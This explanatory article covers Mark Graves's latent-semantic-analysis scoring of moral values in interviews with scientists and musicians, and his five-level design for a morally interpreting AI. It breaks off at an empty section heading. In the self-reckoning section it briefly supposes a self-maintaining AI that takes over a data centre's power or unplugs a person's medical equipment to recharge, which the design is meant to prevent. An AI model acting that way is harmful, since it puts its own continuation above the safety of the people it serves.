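# Mark Graves's computational models of moral psychology and moral formation

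## What is Mark Graves trying to model?

Mark Graves is an American computer scientist and theologian who studies human morality and what an artificial intelligence would need to take part in it. His work involves two quite different kinds of model. The first is a measurement, in which software scores how close an interview transcript is in meaning to short texts that each express a moral value, such as honesty or humility. The second is a design for an AI system that would interpret its surroundings and its own actions in moral terms.

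Graves has applied only the measurement to data. He used latent semantic analysis, a method that represents texts as vectors according to which words occur in similar contexts, on interviews with 27 laboratory scientists and 44 ensemble musicians. The AI system is a conceptual design, which Graves (2022), in *Theological Foundations for Moral Artificial Intelligence*, says "could plausibly be constructed" with an effort comparable to other major AI projects. In *An Interview with Mark Graves on The Making of Moral AI*, by AI & Faith, a non-profit network that brings the world's religions into the ethics of AI, he said he had a vision of how to build moral AI but was not actually trying to, because he did not think all the tools were there yet. He had just become a research fellow of the network, which dates the remark to around 2022, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

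Both kinds of model concern what Graves (2021), in *Emergent Models for Moral AI Spirituality*, calls "interpretive dispositions," which are settled tendencies to take a thing one way rather than another. He holds that experience consists of an encounter and an interpretation. Two people may hear the same request for help, for example, and one takes it as a nuisance while the other takes it as a claim on her time. The words a person chooses in an interview give indirect evidence of such tendencies, while the design would give a machine tendencies of its own.

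### The vocabulary

Graves borrows his terms from psychology and moral philosophy. An apprentice car mechanic can illustrate all of them.

Moral psychology is the empirical study of how people develop morally, reason about right and wrong, and act on it. Suppose a garage has quoted a customer for new brakes, and an apprentice mechanic finds that the old ones will last another year. A moral psychologist wants to know whether she notices a moral question, how she reasons about it, and what she does. One way to find out is a semi-structured interview, in which a researcher asks roughly two dozen questions about a person's goals, influences and values, and follows up on the answers. Graves's measurement method uses transcripts of such interviews.

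A moral exemplar is a person whose conduct others regard as outstanding and worth imitating, such as an older mechanic whom many people in the trade would trust with their own mother's car. The psychologists Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig found that no single profile fitted all exemplars, and distinguished just, brave and caring types.

The older mechanic sees the brake quote as a kind of lie, dislikes it, and tells the customer without agonising. He would do the same next week with nobody watching. He has a virtue, which is a stable disposition to perceive, feel and act well. In the Aristotelian tradition, people acquire virtues largely through practice, much as they acquire a craft.

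In a harder case, the brakes are worn but legal, the customer is short of money, and she drives her grandchildren to school. Honesty, kindness and safety now conflict. Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is the ability to work out what such general goods require in a particular situation. Graves gave AI & Faith his own examples of the problem: whether it matters more to be honest or generous, and whether to be courageous now or build affiliation. He thinks practical wisdom is what a moral AI would need most.

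Moral formation is the process by which habits, practices, relationships and communities shape a person's character. For the apprentice, it includes working for years beside the older mechanic, following the garage's custom of showing customers the worn part, and keeping her job after she admitted to stripping a bolt. If character does grow this way, she will not acquire it by reading the trade's code of ethics, and how a machine could acquire it is an open question.

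### From genomics to moral AI

Graves earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan in 1993. He recalled in AI & Faith's *#WhoWeAre Wednesday* that his dissertation covered knowledge representation (encoding knowledge so that a program can reason with it), machine learning and natural language processing. He first applied AI to genomics, including work on the Human Genome Project. During one of AI's periodic slumps that followed, he worked with databases and studied theology, and in 2005 he completed a master's degree at the Graduate Theological Union and the Jesuit School of Theology in Berkeley.

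For a long time Graves pursued the two subjects separately. He told the podcast ReligionWise, in *Religion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that he first combined them in a research project on care and compassion at Fuller Theological Seminary and Caltech. He had been trying to connect spirituality with neuroscience, and he realised that he could use AI tools throughout, even to understand theological texts. He dates his turn to AI and theology to 2014. He then returned to industry to refresh his technical skills before holding a fellowship at the University of Notre Dame. His work at Fuller and Notre Dame narrowed his interest from general questions about whether an AI could be a person to what moral AI would require. Many of his practical examples come from medicine because his industry work has been in language processing for health care and pharmaceuticals.

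Sources disagree about which posts Graves holds now. AI & Faith's *Mark Graves*, a profile written after he joined the network in February 2022, lists him as its research director, a research associate professor of psychology at Fuller and a visiting scholar at the University of San Francisco. The University of San Francisco's *Mark Graves*, which lists publications up to 2024, calls him an adjunct professor there and puts the Fuller post and the research directorship under "prior experience", although its biographical paragraph still describes him as a director at AI and Faith. ReligionWise introduced him as the network's research director about three years after the release of ChatGPT, so around the end of 2025. Of the three posts in the AI & Faith profile, the directorship is therefore the best supported.

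### From the soul to the machine

The first publications in the sequence are about the human person and the soul rather than AI. In *Peircean Approaches to Emergent Systems in Cognitive Science and Religion* (2007), Graves treated the human person as a set of relationships that run from the subatomic through the biological and cultural to the transcendent. In his book *Mind, Brain and the Elusive Soul* (2008), he asks whether science counts against the existence of the soul, and uses systems theory, the study of wholes whose behaviour depends on how their parts interact, to answer. The book's central image is the synapse, the apparently empty gap between two neurons, where relationships between cells give rise to mind and culture. Graves draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who took from Aristotle the idea that the soul is the form of the body, and he reads "form" as roughly what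 people now mean by information. This matters for his later work because a model can represent relations and information, but nobody knows how to represent an immaterial substance.

People change, although the word "form" suggests something static. The 2014 paper *Gracing Neuroscientific Tendencies of the Embodied Soul*, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, therefore examines how grace could work on a mind that forms habits in a biological brain. Graves describes the brain in terms of tendencies, and looks for them in memory, learning and decision making. A tendency exists even when it is inactive, so the older mechanic is honest even while he is asleep. On this account, the soul is more a potential that informs the body than an actuality.

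Two works from 2017 apply the idea to character. *Habits, Tendencies, and Habitus* (2017) examines how dispositions of mind, body and person fit together. It is a chapter in *Habits in Mind*, a volume edited by Peterson, Van Slyke and colleagues that distinguishes "mere habits" from *habitus*, the theologians' word for a cultivated disposition. A mechanic's routine of wiping a spanner after use is a mere habit, while the mechanic's honesty is a *habitus*. In *Grace and Virtue* (2017), Graves examines how theological and psychological accounts of dispositions and practices bear on each other. He responds to psychologists who had defined virtue partly through narrative identity, the story people tell about who they are. If virtue consists partly of such a story, a transcript of someone telling it is a reasonable place to look for evidence of virtue. The later interview studies rely on something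 like this assumption.

*Shared Moral and Spiritual Development Among Human Persons and Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2017) considers how people's moral reasoning could develop together with that of software or robotic agents that might reach human-level intelligence within a few decades. It draws on the American philosopher Josiah Royce (1855–1916). Royce thought that a community forms when its members keep interpreting one another in light of a shared cause, and that the highest cause is loyalty to loyalty itself, meaning respect and support for other people's devotion to their own good causes. Graves uses this idea as a starting point that humans and AI agents could share without first agreeing on a complete ethical theory.

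The interview studies come next, with the much more modest aim of identifying which values show up when people talk about their work. A project on humility, described on PhilPeople, links them to the earlier papers. The plan was to use computers to analyse interviews with humanitarian exemplars, such as hospice workers and Holocaust rescuers, based on the Aristotelian view that humility forms as a habit and becomes an extension of a person's character. The study of scientists and musicians was part of a larger investigation at Notre Dame during Graves's time there, which also led to the book *Moral and Intellectual Virtues in Practices*, by Reilly, Narvaez, Graves and colleagues.

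Graves has published frequently on AI since 2021. *Emergent Models* asks what it could mean for an AI to have spirituality, which Graves defines as the experience of striving to integrate one's life toward the ultimate value one perceives. The stated goal is to develop computational models of spirituality, not to build a spiritual AI. *Theological Foundations* asks what moral theology can contribute to a system that interprets its world and takes account of itself as part of that world. Both papers predate ChatGPT. A 2023 article proposes an AI "proto-personhood", between a tool and a person, by analogy with an early stage of human development. In 2024 Graves asked whether practical wisdom could give AI a moral purpose where lists of principles fall short, and how one might model morality and spirituality in artificial chaplains. In *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and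 Well-Being*, Graves and Compson (2024) draw on Buddhism and psychological research and consider settings that demand great compassion, such as dementia care. A parallel series of papers, much of it written with the philosopher Emanuele Ratti, concerns the character of the people who build medical AI.

*Gracing of Sociotechnical Virtues* (2025) returns to the theme of 2014 and asks directly whether AI can be virtuous. Two publications from 2026, both on AI & Faith's research list, continue this work. "AI Practical Wisdom and Compassion", in the journal *AI and Ethics*, combines two subjects that Graves had treated separately in 2024. He also discusses them in AI & Faith's podcast *Teaching AI to Care*, where he argues for putting wisdom and compassion ahead of raw intelligence. *Generative AI and Theology* looks back over three years of generative AI in seven pages.

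### Why habit and grace

Habit is the easier of the two to connect with computing. A disposition links a kind of situation to a kind of response, strengthens with repetition, and persists between uses. A programmer could say the same of a trained neural network. The 2025 paper makes the connection explicit by extending the human dispositions behind virtue to "computational dispositions".

Graves has not always thought that machines share the human gap between knowing what is moral and doing it. He told AI & Faith that people can study morality without becoming more moral, but that for a computer "there's no disconnect", so a machine will act on respect for human dignity if it is built in the right way. That is true of hand-written code, but it describes language models poorly, because they learn their behaviour from examples and can explain a rule that they go on to break. Graves comes close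 to conceding this in an essay for the University of San Francisco on moral attention, the cultivated habit of noticing what is ethically at stake in a situation. He asked ChatGPT to define the term and found the definition as thorough as any he could write, yet he still thought that an AI would need ethically relevant data and additional training to get better at paying that kind of attention.

In Christian theology, grace is unearned help from God. Graves opened his conversation with AI & Faith with Ephesians 2:8-9, a biblical passage on this point. He explained that humility is essential in a field with so many unknowns. He can describe a person's striving with psychological and theological theories, but he wants to leave room for what they cannot explain. He would like an advanced AI to be capable, together with humans, of being "a means or place of grace", and does not aim to build it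 on a specific moral theory.

A reader without religious belief can accept the humility and leave the rest without changing any score in the interview studies. The AI papers are harder to separate from the theology. *Gracing of Sociotechnical Virtues* proposes the capacity to receive grace as its threshold for virtue, and no experiment could show whether a machine meets it. Graves seems comfortable with that. On ReligionWise, he asked who we are to say that God can't use AI if it ever grows enough to hold spiritual conversations, and he granted in the same answer that this was, in a sense, pushing the matter off into mystery.

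## Can a computer measure moral values in what people say?

The interview studies are easier to evaluate because they produce numbers that other researchers can check and dispute. They rely on the assumption that if someone cares about honesty, an hour of that person's talk will resemble a short text about honesty, even if the person never uses the word "honesty".

Before Graves used interviews this way, the psychologist Kevin Reimer and several co-authors published a 2012 study of 80 caregivers in L'Arche, a network of communities where they live with adults who have developmental disabilities. The caregivers talked about themselves in the past, present and future, and in their close relationships. Software compared their answers with four paragraphs describing a just, a brave, a caring and a religious person. Experienced caregivers expressed these traits more explicitly than novices did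 when they talked about the future and about romantic partners. Reimer's group suggested that humanitarian commitment develops partly as people imagine reaching future goals, and partly as they follow the example of those closest to them.

Both groups of caregivers did the same work in the same communities, so job vocabulary could not easily explain the difference, although the veterans had had more time to pick up L'Arche's own way of talking. Job vocabulary could more easily explain differences in Graves's later comparison of scientists with musicians, because those groups do different work.

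Graves calls such paragraphs moral descriptors and traces these four to Lawrence Walker's research on the personalities of exemplars, some of it with Karl Hennig. He reused them so that researchers could eventually compare his results with others'.

### From word counts to a score

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is based on the linguist Zellig Harris's observation that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same words. "Cat" and "dog" both occur near "feeding" and "petting", while "climbing" and "fetching" help to tell them apart.

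The procedure starts with a large sample of ordinary English and uses the interviews later. Graves used an 11-million-word collection of novels, newspaper articles and other texts at reading levels from kindergarten to the first year of college. *Varieties of Religious Cognition* (Reimer, Dueck and colleagues, 2010), an LSA study of Jews, Muslims and Christians, describes other collections, including psychology textbooks and scientific abstracts. The choice of collection matters because the software can only use associations found in it.

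The software counts how often each word occurs in each document and enters the counts in a table, X, with a row for every word and a column for every document. A standard operation in linear algebra, singular value decomposition, then rewrites the table as a product of three simpler ones:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

U describes the words, V describes the documents, and Σ lists how much each underlying dimension contributes to the whole. LSA keeps only the 300 dimensions that contribute most. With so few dimensions, words used in similar contexts end up close together. A passage about lying can therefore be close to a passage about deceit even if they share no words.

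The software uses a new text's word counts to place it in this space. Graves's example is the sentence "You should tell the truth". The software drops very common words such as "you" and "the", which leaves "tell" and "truth". With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the sentence becomes a list, q, of two ones and 4,998 zeros. Multiplying q by the transpose of the 300 retained columns of U gives U₃₀₀ᵀq, a vector of 300 numbers (some versions of LSA also rescale the dimensions). The software processes interviews and descriptors in the same way.

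The score is the cosine of the angle between the interview's vector, a, and the descriptor's vector, b:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. Suppose the space had two dimensions, with the descriptor at (3, 4) and the interview at (8, 6). The top is then 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48. The lengths are 5 and 10, so the score is 48/50, or 0.96. If the speaker says everything twice, the interview moves to (16, 12). The top doubles to 96, the length of the interview's vector doubles to 20, and the score is 96/100, still 0.96. The method needs this property here because Graves's interviews average about 7,500 words and his honesty descriptor has fewer than 40.

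Cosines can range from −1 to 1, and Graves notes that most fall between 0 and 1. Their absolute size means little, because a descriptor full of everyday words may have higher cosines with all interviews than one with rarer words. Comparing two groups on the same descriptor is therefore safer than comparing one group on two descriptors.

LSA counts words but ignores their order, so it gives "I told the truth and he lied" and "He told the truth and I lied" the same vector. Over a long interview, such confusions may partly cancel out. Graves also weighs them against the faults of the usual method, in which trained people tag passages by hand. That work is slow, coders disagree, and a coder who tags short extracts can miss a theme that runs through the whole conversation. Another advantage of a descriptor is that anyone can read it and see what the researcher has assumed honesty to be.

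### Humility and generosity

Graves took part in two projects of this kind from 2015. In *Investigating Implicit Aspects of Virtue* (2015), Van Slyke and Graves described how the humility project would analyse its interviews with Holocaust rescuers, hospice workers and other humanitarians. They planned to use latent semantic analysis (LSA) to measure similarities in what the interviewees said, and two other techniques to map how the interviewees understood themselves.

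In the 2010 study of religious believers, Reimer and colleagues interviewed 60 people whom religious leaders had nominated as exemplars, and asked them what kind of person they were with their parents, a partner, a best friend and God. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn the LSA scores into a flat map, with similar answers close together. Because flattening can distort distances, they also ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which groups the most similar items step by step. They had expected answers about God to fall near answers about parents, but found them far apart in all three religions, so the method can produce results that its users don't expect. However, they named the axes of their maps by subjective judgement.

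Van Slyke and Graves presented the humility project at a conference in March 2015 but do not appear to have published its scores. Humility would be hard to measure this way because people can show it without talking about it, as a rescuer does when he says he only did what anyone would have done. Someone who talks at length about knowing his limits may also be somewhat proud of that knowledge.

The second project added a measure of behaviour. In *Economic Behavioral and Semantic Analysis of Generosity and Fairness in L’Arche Caregivers* (2015), Graves, Reimer and colleagues studied 48 caregivers through life-story interviews and dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. The caregivers varied in how much they gave and in how they judged fairness, giving some weight to equal shares and some to the largest total. Using LSA, the researchers found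 significant differences among the caregivers' scores for justice, bravery, caring and generosity towards others. The published abstract gives no correlation between how generously caregivers talked and how much they gave, which would have tested the method. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory tasks have trouble capturing exemplary virtue. A game with small sums adds little to the evidence of generosity from people who have spent decades caring for others.

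### Scientists and musicians

Graves's fullest study, the one from Notre Dame, interviewed 27 scientists and 44 musicians from the United States and the United Kingdom. The scientists ranged from undergraduate assistants to tenured professors, and the musicians from amateur players to music directors. Each interview lasted about an hour and included questions such as what qualities a good scientist or musician has and what had inspired the person to become one.

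Graves scored every transcript against twelve descriptors. Four came from the L'Arche research, and he and his collaborators wrote the other eight, for honesty, integrity, humility, trust, accountability, skepticism, communication and charity. They began with 34 virtue terms from philosophy and psychology and reduced these to 14 codes using grounded theory, a method that builds categories through repeated comparison of the material. They then used factor analysis, which identifies scores that rise and fall together, to pick eight descriptors that seemed to contribute independently.

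The team also tested the descriptors sentence by sentence. They kept a sentence only if its cosine was at least 0.3 with its own descriptor and no higher than 0.3 with any other. Graves chose the cutoff from experience and by analogy with common practice for correlations. The test kept the eight descriptors distinct, but Graves warns that short sentences often contain too few words for LSA to work well. For example, "Be humble", which stayed in the final humility text, has hardly any content for the software to use.

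A statistical test of all twelve scores together found differences between the two professions and between the two countries, but not between men and women. Three descriptors differed significantly between the professions, but no single descriptor differed significantly between the countries once Graves had corrected for the number of tests.

| Descriptor | Scientists (mean cosine) | Musicians (mean cosine) | t statistic | Approximate gap in standard deviations |
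|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .215 | .146 | 11.608 | 2.8 |
| Integrity | .301 | .269 | 4.407 | 1.1 |
| Religious | .201 | .273 | 5.786 | 1.4 |

All three differences had a p-value below .001, so chance is a poor explanation for them. The last column shows the size of each difference relative to the spread of scores within the groups. Graves does not report these values, which were calculated from his t statistics and group sizes. The other nine descriptors showed no significant difference, and Graves does not give their means.

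Graves suggests that honesty and integrity are close to preconditions for being a scientist. A researcher with only a little skepticism can still do fair work, but colleagues may no longer consider someone who fabricates results a scientist. Musicians have more freedom, since a performer may depart from a composer's instructions for good artistic reasons and be "dishonest" only to the composer's intent.

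### Values or vocabulary?

The honesty descriptor includes advice to "stick to the evidence" and "provide accurate information", and a warning against "fabrication", a standard term for a type of scientific misconduct. Laboratory scientists routinely talk about evidence and accuracy, even when they aren't making a moral point. The size of the gap also suggests that vocabulary affects the scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen scientist would outscore a randomly chosen musician on honesty about 98 times in 100. Two professions are much more likely to differ that much in the words they use than in how much they care about honesty.

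The religious result is even weaker evidence of values. Its descriptor mentions God, church, prayer, worship and the Bible, and the musicians in the sample performed religious music. An atheist violinist could therefore score high by describing a week of rehearsals in a church. Graves notes that the repertoire may have affected the scores, and that scientists may deliberately leave out their religious commitments when they talk about work.

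Graves replies to a related objection, that honesty and integrity are more relevant to science than to music. He argues that, if so, other values relevant to science, especially skepticism, should also have been higher among the scientists, and they were not. This also counts against the vocabulary objection, because the skepticism descriptor contains the words "data", "results" and "conclusions".

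This reply is good but not decisive. The same descriptor includes the questions "Does it sound right?" and "Do I see any mistakes?", which suit a rehearsal as well as a laboratory, so musicians' and scientists' language may have matched it equally well. When scientists discuss their values in American Scientist's *Scientists Reflect about Ethics and Trust*, they list skepticism with curiosity and honesty among the virtues that make science trustworthy. If LSA finds no more skepticism in scientists than in musicians, the descriptor may have missed it.

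Two of the other descriptors are harder to reconcile with the idea that scientists put more weight on honesty in general. The humility text includes the word "honest" three times, in phrases such as "Be honest about failures", and the text for a just person includes "truthful", "honest", "integrity" and "trustworthy". One would expect scientists to lead on these as well, but neither showed a significant difference. The scientists' lead appears in the text that mentions evidence and accurate information. This comparison is inconclusive, because the humility and just-person texts contain many other words and a non-significant result does not prove that the groups are equal.

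Of the findings, the integrity result is the hardest to attribute to the wording of the descriptors. The integrity descriptor mostly concerns motives, such as doing something "for its own sake" and resisting temptation, and contains little laboratory language. It does mention "work" twice, though, and an amateur clarinettist may not think of playing as work.

Graves notes that the results depend on the wording of the descriptors, the questions and the collection of English text used to build the semantic space. He adds that the people sampled may not represent their professions, and that scoring each interview as a single text may hide differences between answers.

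The study also did not measure conduct. A dishonest mechanic can talk about honest work as fluently as an honest one, perhaps more fluently, because he needs to reassure customers. Scientists also have a long public tradition of describing the good scientist, which *Objectivity, honesty, and integrity* (Hajek, Paul and ten Hagen, 2024) traces across physics, psychology and history. Someone asked what makes a good scientist may therefore give the profession's official answer.

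A companion survey suggests that such answers may reveal little about behaviour. Reilly and Narvaez asked 259 laboratory scientists in the United States how a good scientist ideally behaves, how they themselves would ideally behave, and how they actually behaved at work. Ideals and laboratory climate together explained at most about 14 percent of the variation in bad behaviour and about 6 percent in helpful behaviour. Scientists with high intellectual ideals for themselves reported less bad behaviour. Those with high relational ideals reported slightly more, after adjusting for their other ideals and laboratory climate. All of this behaviour was self-reported, so the survey shows only a loose match between how scientists say they should act and how they say they do.

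Reimer and colleagues cite one of LSA's successes, grading undergraduate psychology essays with strong reliability when compared with human markers. Knowing psychology consists partly in using its terms together correctly, so a measure of word use comes close to measuring that knowledge. It is a less direct measure of honesty, because being honest does not consist in using the vocabulary of honesty.

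### Honesty inside a practice

The 2022 book from the same project offers a way to defend the scientists' result. Reilly and colleagues follow the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that people learn virtues through practices, meaning shared activities such as science, farming or music that aim at particular goods. They describe virtue using "4 Es": it aims at worthwhile ends, forms a consistent ethic or way of being, emerges as a person adapts to circumstances, and is an excellence that helps the person realise what is valuable. They also distinguish being good at one's craft, which draws on intellectual virtue, from contributing to the world as a good human being, which draws on moral virtue.

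On this view, sticking to the evidence is part of what honesty means in a laboratory, so a measure of that honesty should include scientific vocabulary. But this defence makes the comparison with musicians harder to interpret. If honesty in an ensemble takes another form, such as admitting that one has not learned the part, a descriptor that mentions evidence will be biased towards scientists. The scores could show that scientists have a scientific kind of honesty without showing that they are more honest than musicians.

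The book relies less on software than the earlier study did. Human coders tagged the interviews for honesty, integrity and trust, and for three intellectual virtues (precision, imagination and creativity). A separate chapter contains a computational analysis. It reports significant differences by gender as well as by profession, whereas Graves had previously found none by gender, so his earlier null results may depend on which descriptors he used. Reilly and colleagues present their evidence as support for MacIntyre's claim that practices and traditions are central to understanding the virtues. Interviews are much better suited to testing this claim about how people understand virtue than to finding out who is virtuous.

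### What language models change

LSA was already an old technique when Graves applied it to scientists and musicians. In *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), Zangari, Greco and colleagues review its successors, which researchers train on texts that people have labelled for moral content. One of the main models, BERT, takes into account the words on both sides of each word, so it can distinguish "I told the truth and he lied" from "he told the truth and I lied".

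Much of that work sorts text by moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These categories are too coarse for Graves's purposes. Zangari and colleagues put both honesty and integrity under fairness, so a tool that reported only the five foundations could not capture his main result. They also note doubts about how reliably the texts are labelled, and mistakes in the labels carry over to any model trained on them.

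With the large language models of 2025 and 2026, researchers no longer need a special training set. A researcher can give a model a complete interview and a definition of honesty, then ask for a score and the passages that support it. The model can distinguish a scientist who mentions evidence while describing a microscope from one who explains why she withdrew a paper. It can also consider the question that prompted an answer, which Graves's method left out. A reader can then check the passages, whereas an LSA cosine of .215 does not point to any particular sentence.

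LSA still has some advantages over language models. It always gives the same score when run with the same collection of English text and the same settings, and anyone can inspect the whole calculation. A language model's score can change with the wording of the request or with a new version of the model. Zangari and colleagues also discuss moral tendencies that models pick up from their training text. That text probably includes many descriptions of scrupulous scientists and devout church musicians, so a model that can identify the speaker's profession from the transcript could reproduce the stereotype in its scores.

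## What would an AI need in order to interpret its world morally?

Graves's second project concerns a machine that, unlike software that scores an interview for honesty, would make its own decisions and have to consider how they affect people. He calls this moral AI, meaning AI that can navigate the moral dimension of its world and predict the moral consequences of its actions.

In *Theological Foundations*, Graves imagines an AI about as intelligent as a non-human animal and asks what else it would need to take part in human social life. He concludes that it would need models of its world at five levels, from physical objects up to moral ideals. It would also have to represent its own existence in that world at each level, which he calls self-reckoning. Graves does not claim that such an AI would be conscious or have any insight into its own processing.

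### A loaf of bread at five levels

Graves explains the levels with a loaf of bread. Using the loaf as a paperweight is a physical interpretation, and eating it is a biological one. Reaching for it out of hunger is psychological, sharing it with another person is social, and giving it to the hungry is moral.

The idea comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a thing's meaning consists of its conceivable practical effects. On this view, "bread" means everything that someone could do with bread. Peirce's rule also helps a designer decide what an AI doesn't need to represent. A robot that carries bread needs to represent the bread's weight and perhaps whether it contains nuts, but not the position of every crumb.

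Graves takes the levels from systems theory. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who founded the field in the 1940s, sorted the sciences into physical, biological, psychological and social, and looked for principles that held across all four. The philosopher Philip Clayton suggested a fifth level for spiritual activity, and Graves places moral principles there. Graves uses the levels to organise an AI's interpretations, rather than to describe reality as von Bertalanffy wanted to, so he does not have to prove that the world itself has five levels.

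Physical models give objects a place and a boundary. Biological models add growth, nutrition and reproduction, so bread can count as food. Psychological models add what animals perceive and do, including their responses to pleasure and pain. Sociotechnical models, which treat people and technology together, add language, relationships and rules. Moral-spiritual models contain the values that people believe hold across cultures, and ethical theories about those values.

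The top two levels, the social and the moral-spiritual, are the hardest to tell apart. In Graves's example, a care robot that has to weigh a duty to help against a duty not to harm could draw on its social models and those at lower levels. It would need the moral-spiritual level to decide whether to reason from duties at all, or from an ethic of care. Graves would fill that level with ethical systems from many cultures and religions, partly to reduce the bias of the culture that built the machine.

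Each level depends on those beneath it. A gift of bread to a hungry person requires a relationship between two people, a feeling of hunger, a body that needs food, and a loaf that can change hands. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that two situations cannot differ at a higher level unless they also differ at a lower one. Suppose two identical loaves lie on a table, and one of them was stolen. They differ morally because people did different things to get them, so a camera pointed at the table would miss the difference.

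Graves uses the Spanish-Salvadoran theologian Ignacio Ellacuría to bring that history in. Ellacuría held that reality includes a social realm, which he called historical reality, as well as the natural one. He also argued that people already bear some responsibility for what they perceive and how they perceive it, rather than first perceiving a neutral object and then thinking about its ethics. Graves concludes that engineers cannot simply add morality to a finished AI.

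This is sound engineering advice. If a robot's vision software reports a hungry man as "obstacle, 1.7 metres tall", an ethics program that receives only that report cannot recover what it left out. Graves's further claim, that all the perceptions of a complete moral AI would be intrinsically moral, is harder to accept. Ellacuría was writing about people, whom others can hold responsible for looking away, whereas nobody blames a camera for what it misses.

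### The AI in its own picture

A robot could have a perfect map of a building, with every robot marked on it, and still lack the information that it is the third robot from the left. Graves therefore adds five stages of self-reckoning to the five levels.

| Level | What the AI models in the world | Stage of self-reckoning | What the AI models about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Objects in real or virtual space and time | Extent | Its position and size, and the boundaries of others |
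| Biological | Growth, nutrition and reproduction | Self-maintaining process | Its need for energy and hardware, and the effect on others of meeting it |
| Psychological | Perception, behaviour, pleasure and pain | Causal actor | How its actions affect the goals of others |
| Sociotechnical | Language, relationships, rules and technology | Sociotechnical actor | Its part in social life, and the human needs it must allow for |
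| Moral-spiritual | Values, principles and ethical theories | Moral actor | How its conduct compares with moral norms |

The early stages are meant to contain the beginnings of morality. At the second stage, the AI has to keep itself running without behaving like a computer virus or a program that takes over a data centre's power supply. At the third, it might calculate whether it is better to flee from a threat or fight it. "Better" here means only "less damaging", but Graves sees it as a precursor of the social and ethical senses of the word.

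Graves takes the term "actor" from the psychologist Dan McAdams, who describes three layers of the human self. As an actor, a person responds to situations according to stable traits. As an agent, she has goals and plans, and as an author she tells a story that gives her life unity and purpose. Graves aims only for the actor, a system that can evaluate its actions morally without having motives, which lets him postpone the question of what a machine could want.

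An actor also has to develop, and Graves relies on the Jesuit theologian Donald Gelpi to explain how. Gelpi built on Peirce's account of experience as encounter and interpretation. He held that a self grows because its decisions form habits that shape its later decisions. For an AI, Graves requires only that the system learn from its decisions in a way that affects future ones, which he notes most machine learning systems already do.

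Graves briefly mentions a robot that delivers food. Suppose such a robot is taking a hot meal to a woman who cannot leave her flat. At the first stage, it represents its own width and stops short of her walking frame. At the second, it checks that its battery will last and does not unplug her medical equipment to recharge. As a causal actor, it predicts that she will be unable to reach a meal left on the floor. As a sociotechnical actor, it represents that she is expecting a delivery and that its visits may be replacing those of a person she used to talk to. As a moral actor, it compares all this with norms such as respect for her dignity.

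Now suppose a hungry man outside the building asks for the meal. Software that only counts deliveries would treat him as a delay. Graves's AI would represent a conflict between the man's need and a promise to the woman, and would include itself as the one holding the food. The models alone do not determine what it should do next, which Graves leaves to practical wisdom.

The psychologists Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer found that moral exemplars treat their personal ambitions as a means to communal ends, while other people tend to see the two as conflicting. Graves would similarly like an AI's higher-level models to supply the purposes of its lower-level ones. The robot would save its battery so that it could deliver the meal, and it would deliver the meal because someone needs to eat.

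### Does an AI have a body?

The bread example depends on hunger, and an AI does not get hungry. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, stresses that human intelligence is embodied and that AI lacks a living body. Harris Wiseman, writing on AI and spiritual direction, considers it obvious that generative AI is not spiritual, because it has no body, intuition, spiritual hunger or relationships.

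Graves answers that AI has a different kind of body. He began developing this idea in *Emergent Models*, which is about emergence, where a whole has properties that its parts lack. In weak emergence, the whole has new patterns but no new kinds of cause, while in strong emergence each level has its own causes and regularities. Graves argues that the human levels emerge strongly from one another, and that computers have corresponding levels of hardware, software, computation and sociotechnical systems.

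Graves's argument relies on what the anthropologist Terrence Deacon calls a constitutive absence. Deacon's example is the empty hole at the centre of a wheel, which allows the wheel to turn. Graves finds similar gaps at the boundaries between levels. Each position in a DNA strand can hold any of four bases, and evolution acts on which base it holds. Similarly, a bit is a place for a 0 or a 1, and a word or symbol is a place for a meaning.

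The comparison is ingenious, but the computer case supports only weak emergence. An engineer who knew a machine's circuits and inputs could in principle work out every step of a program. Describing the machine as running a program is far more useful, but it does not add a new cause. Graves's 2022 design does not need strong emergence, however. He says in a footnote that he is not claiming it, and that the AI would model each level as if it had its own causes.

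In 2023 Graves used the computer levels to describe AI embodiment. Hardware corresponds to the physical body, and software to the biological processes that keep a body active. Computation corresponds to psychology, with data as perception, algorithms as behaviour and models as interpretation. Sociotechnical relations correspond to social life. Such a body could span several continents. Graves called an AI of this kind a proto-person. It would respond to its world and have a simple form of experience, but would lack the self needed to recognise the experience as its own.

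He also borrowed the idea of an affordance, a possible use that something offers to a particular creature. A cup affords grasping to an animal with hands. A message affords various replies to a chatbot, and the chatbot's training affects which ones are available. Graves suggested that a language model trained on the writings of Nobel Peace Prize winners and other moral exemplars would "perceive" the same message differently because it would be disposed to answer differently.

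Graves applied the argument to *Antiqua et Nova* in AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence*. He wrote that AI's different embodiment does not prevent it from operating in the world and should not be dismissed as morally irrelevant. His point counters the view that AI is pure mathematics, since a data centre has a location, uses electricity and affects its neighbours.

It answers the objection about hunger less well. A living body gives its owner something to lose, whereas a machine does not suffer when its battery runs flat. Graves replies that a system can model a concern without sharing it, much as a dispassionate social scientist can study a religious community respectfully. He grants that researchers with their own spirituality might build better models, and that his AI might lack the commitment to itself that emotion gives people. So his design could perhaps recognise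 that the man outside is hungry, but nothing in it would make the hunger matter to the machine.

Graves also has an ethical reason for keeping the question open. In *Emergent Models*, he argues that it would be wrong to build a care robot and prevent it from caring. He accepts that this argument does not apply if a caring robot is impossible, but he thinks that refusing to investigate could undermine a commitment to care.

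### An analogy without a specification

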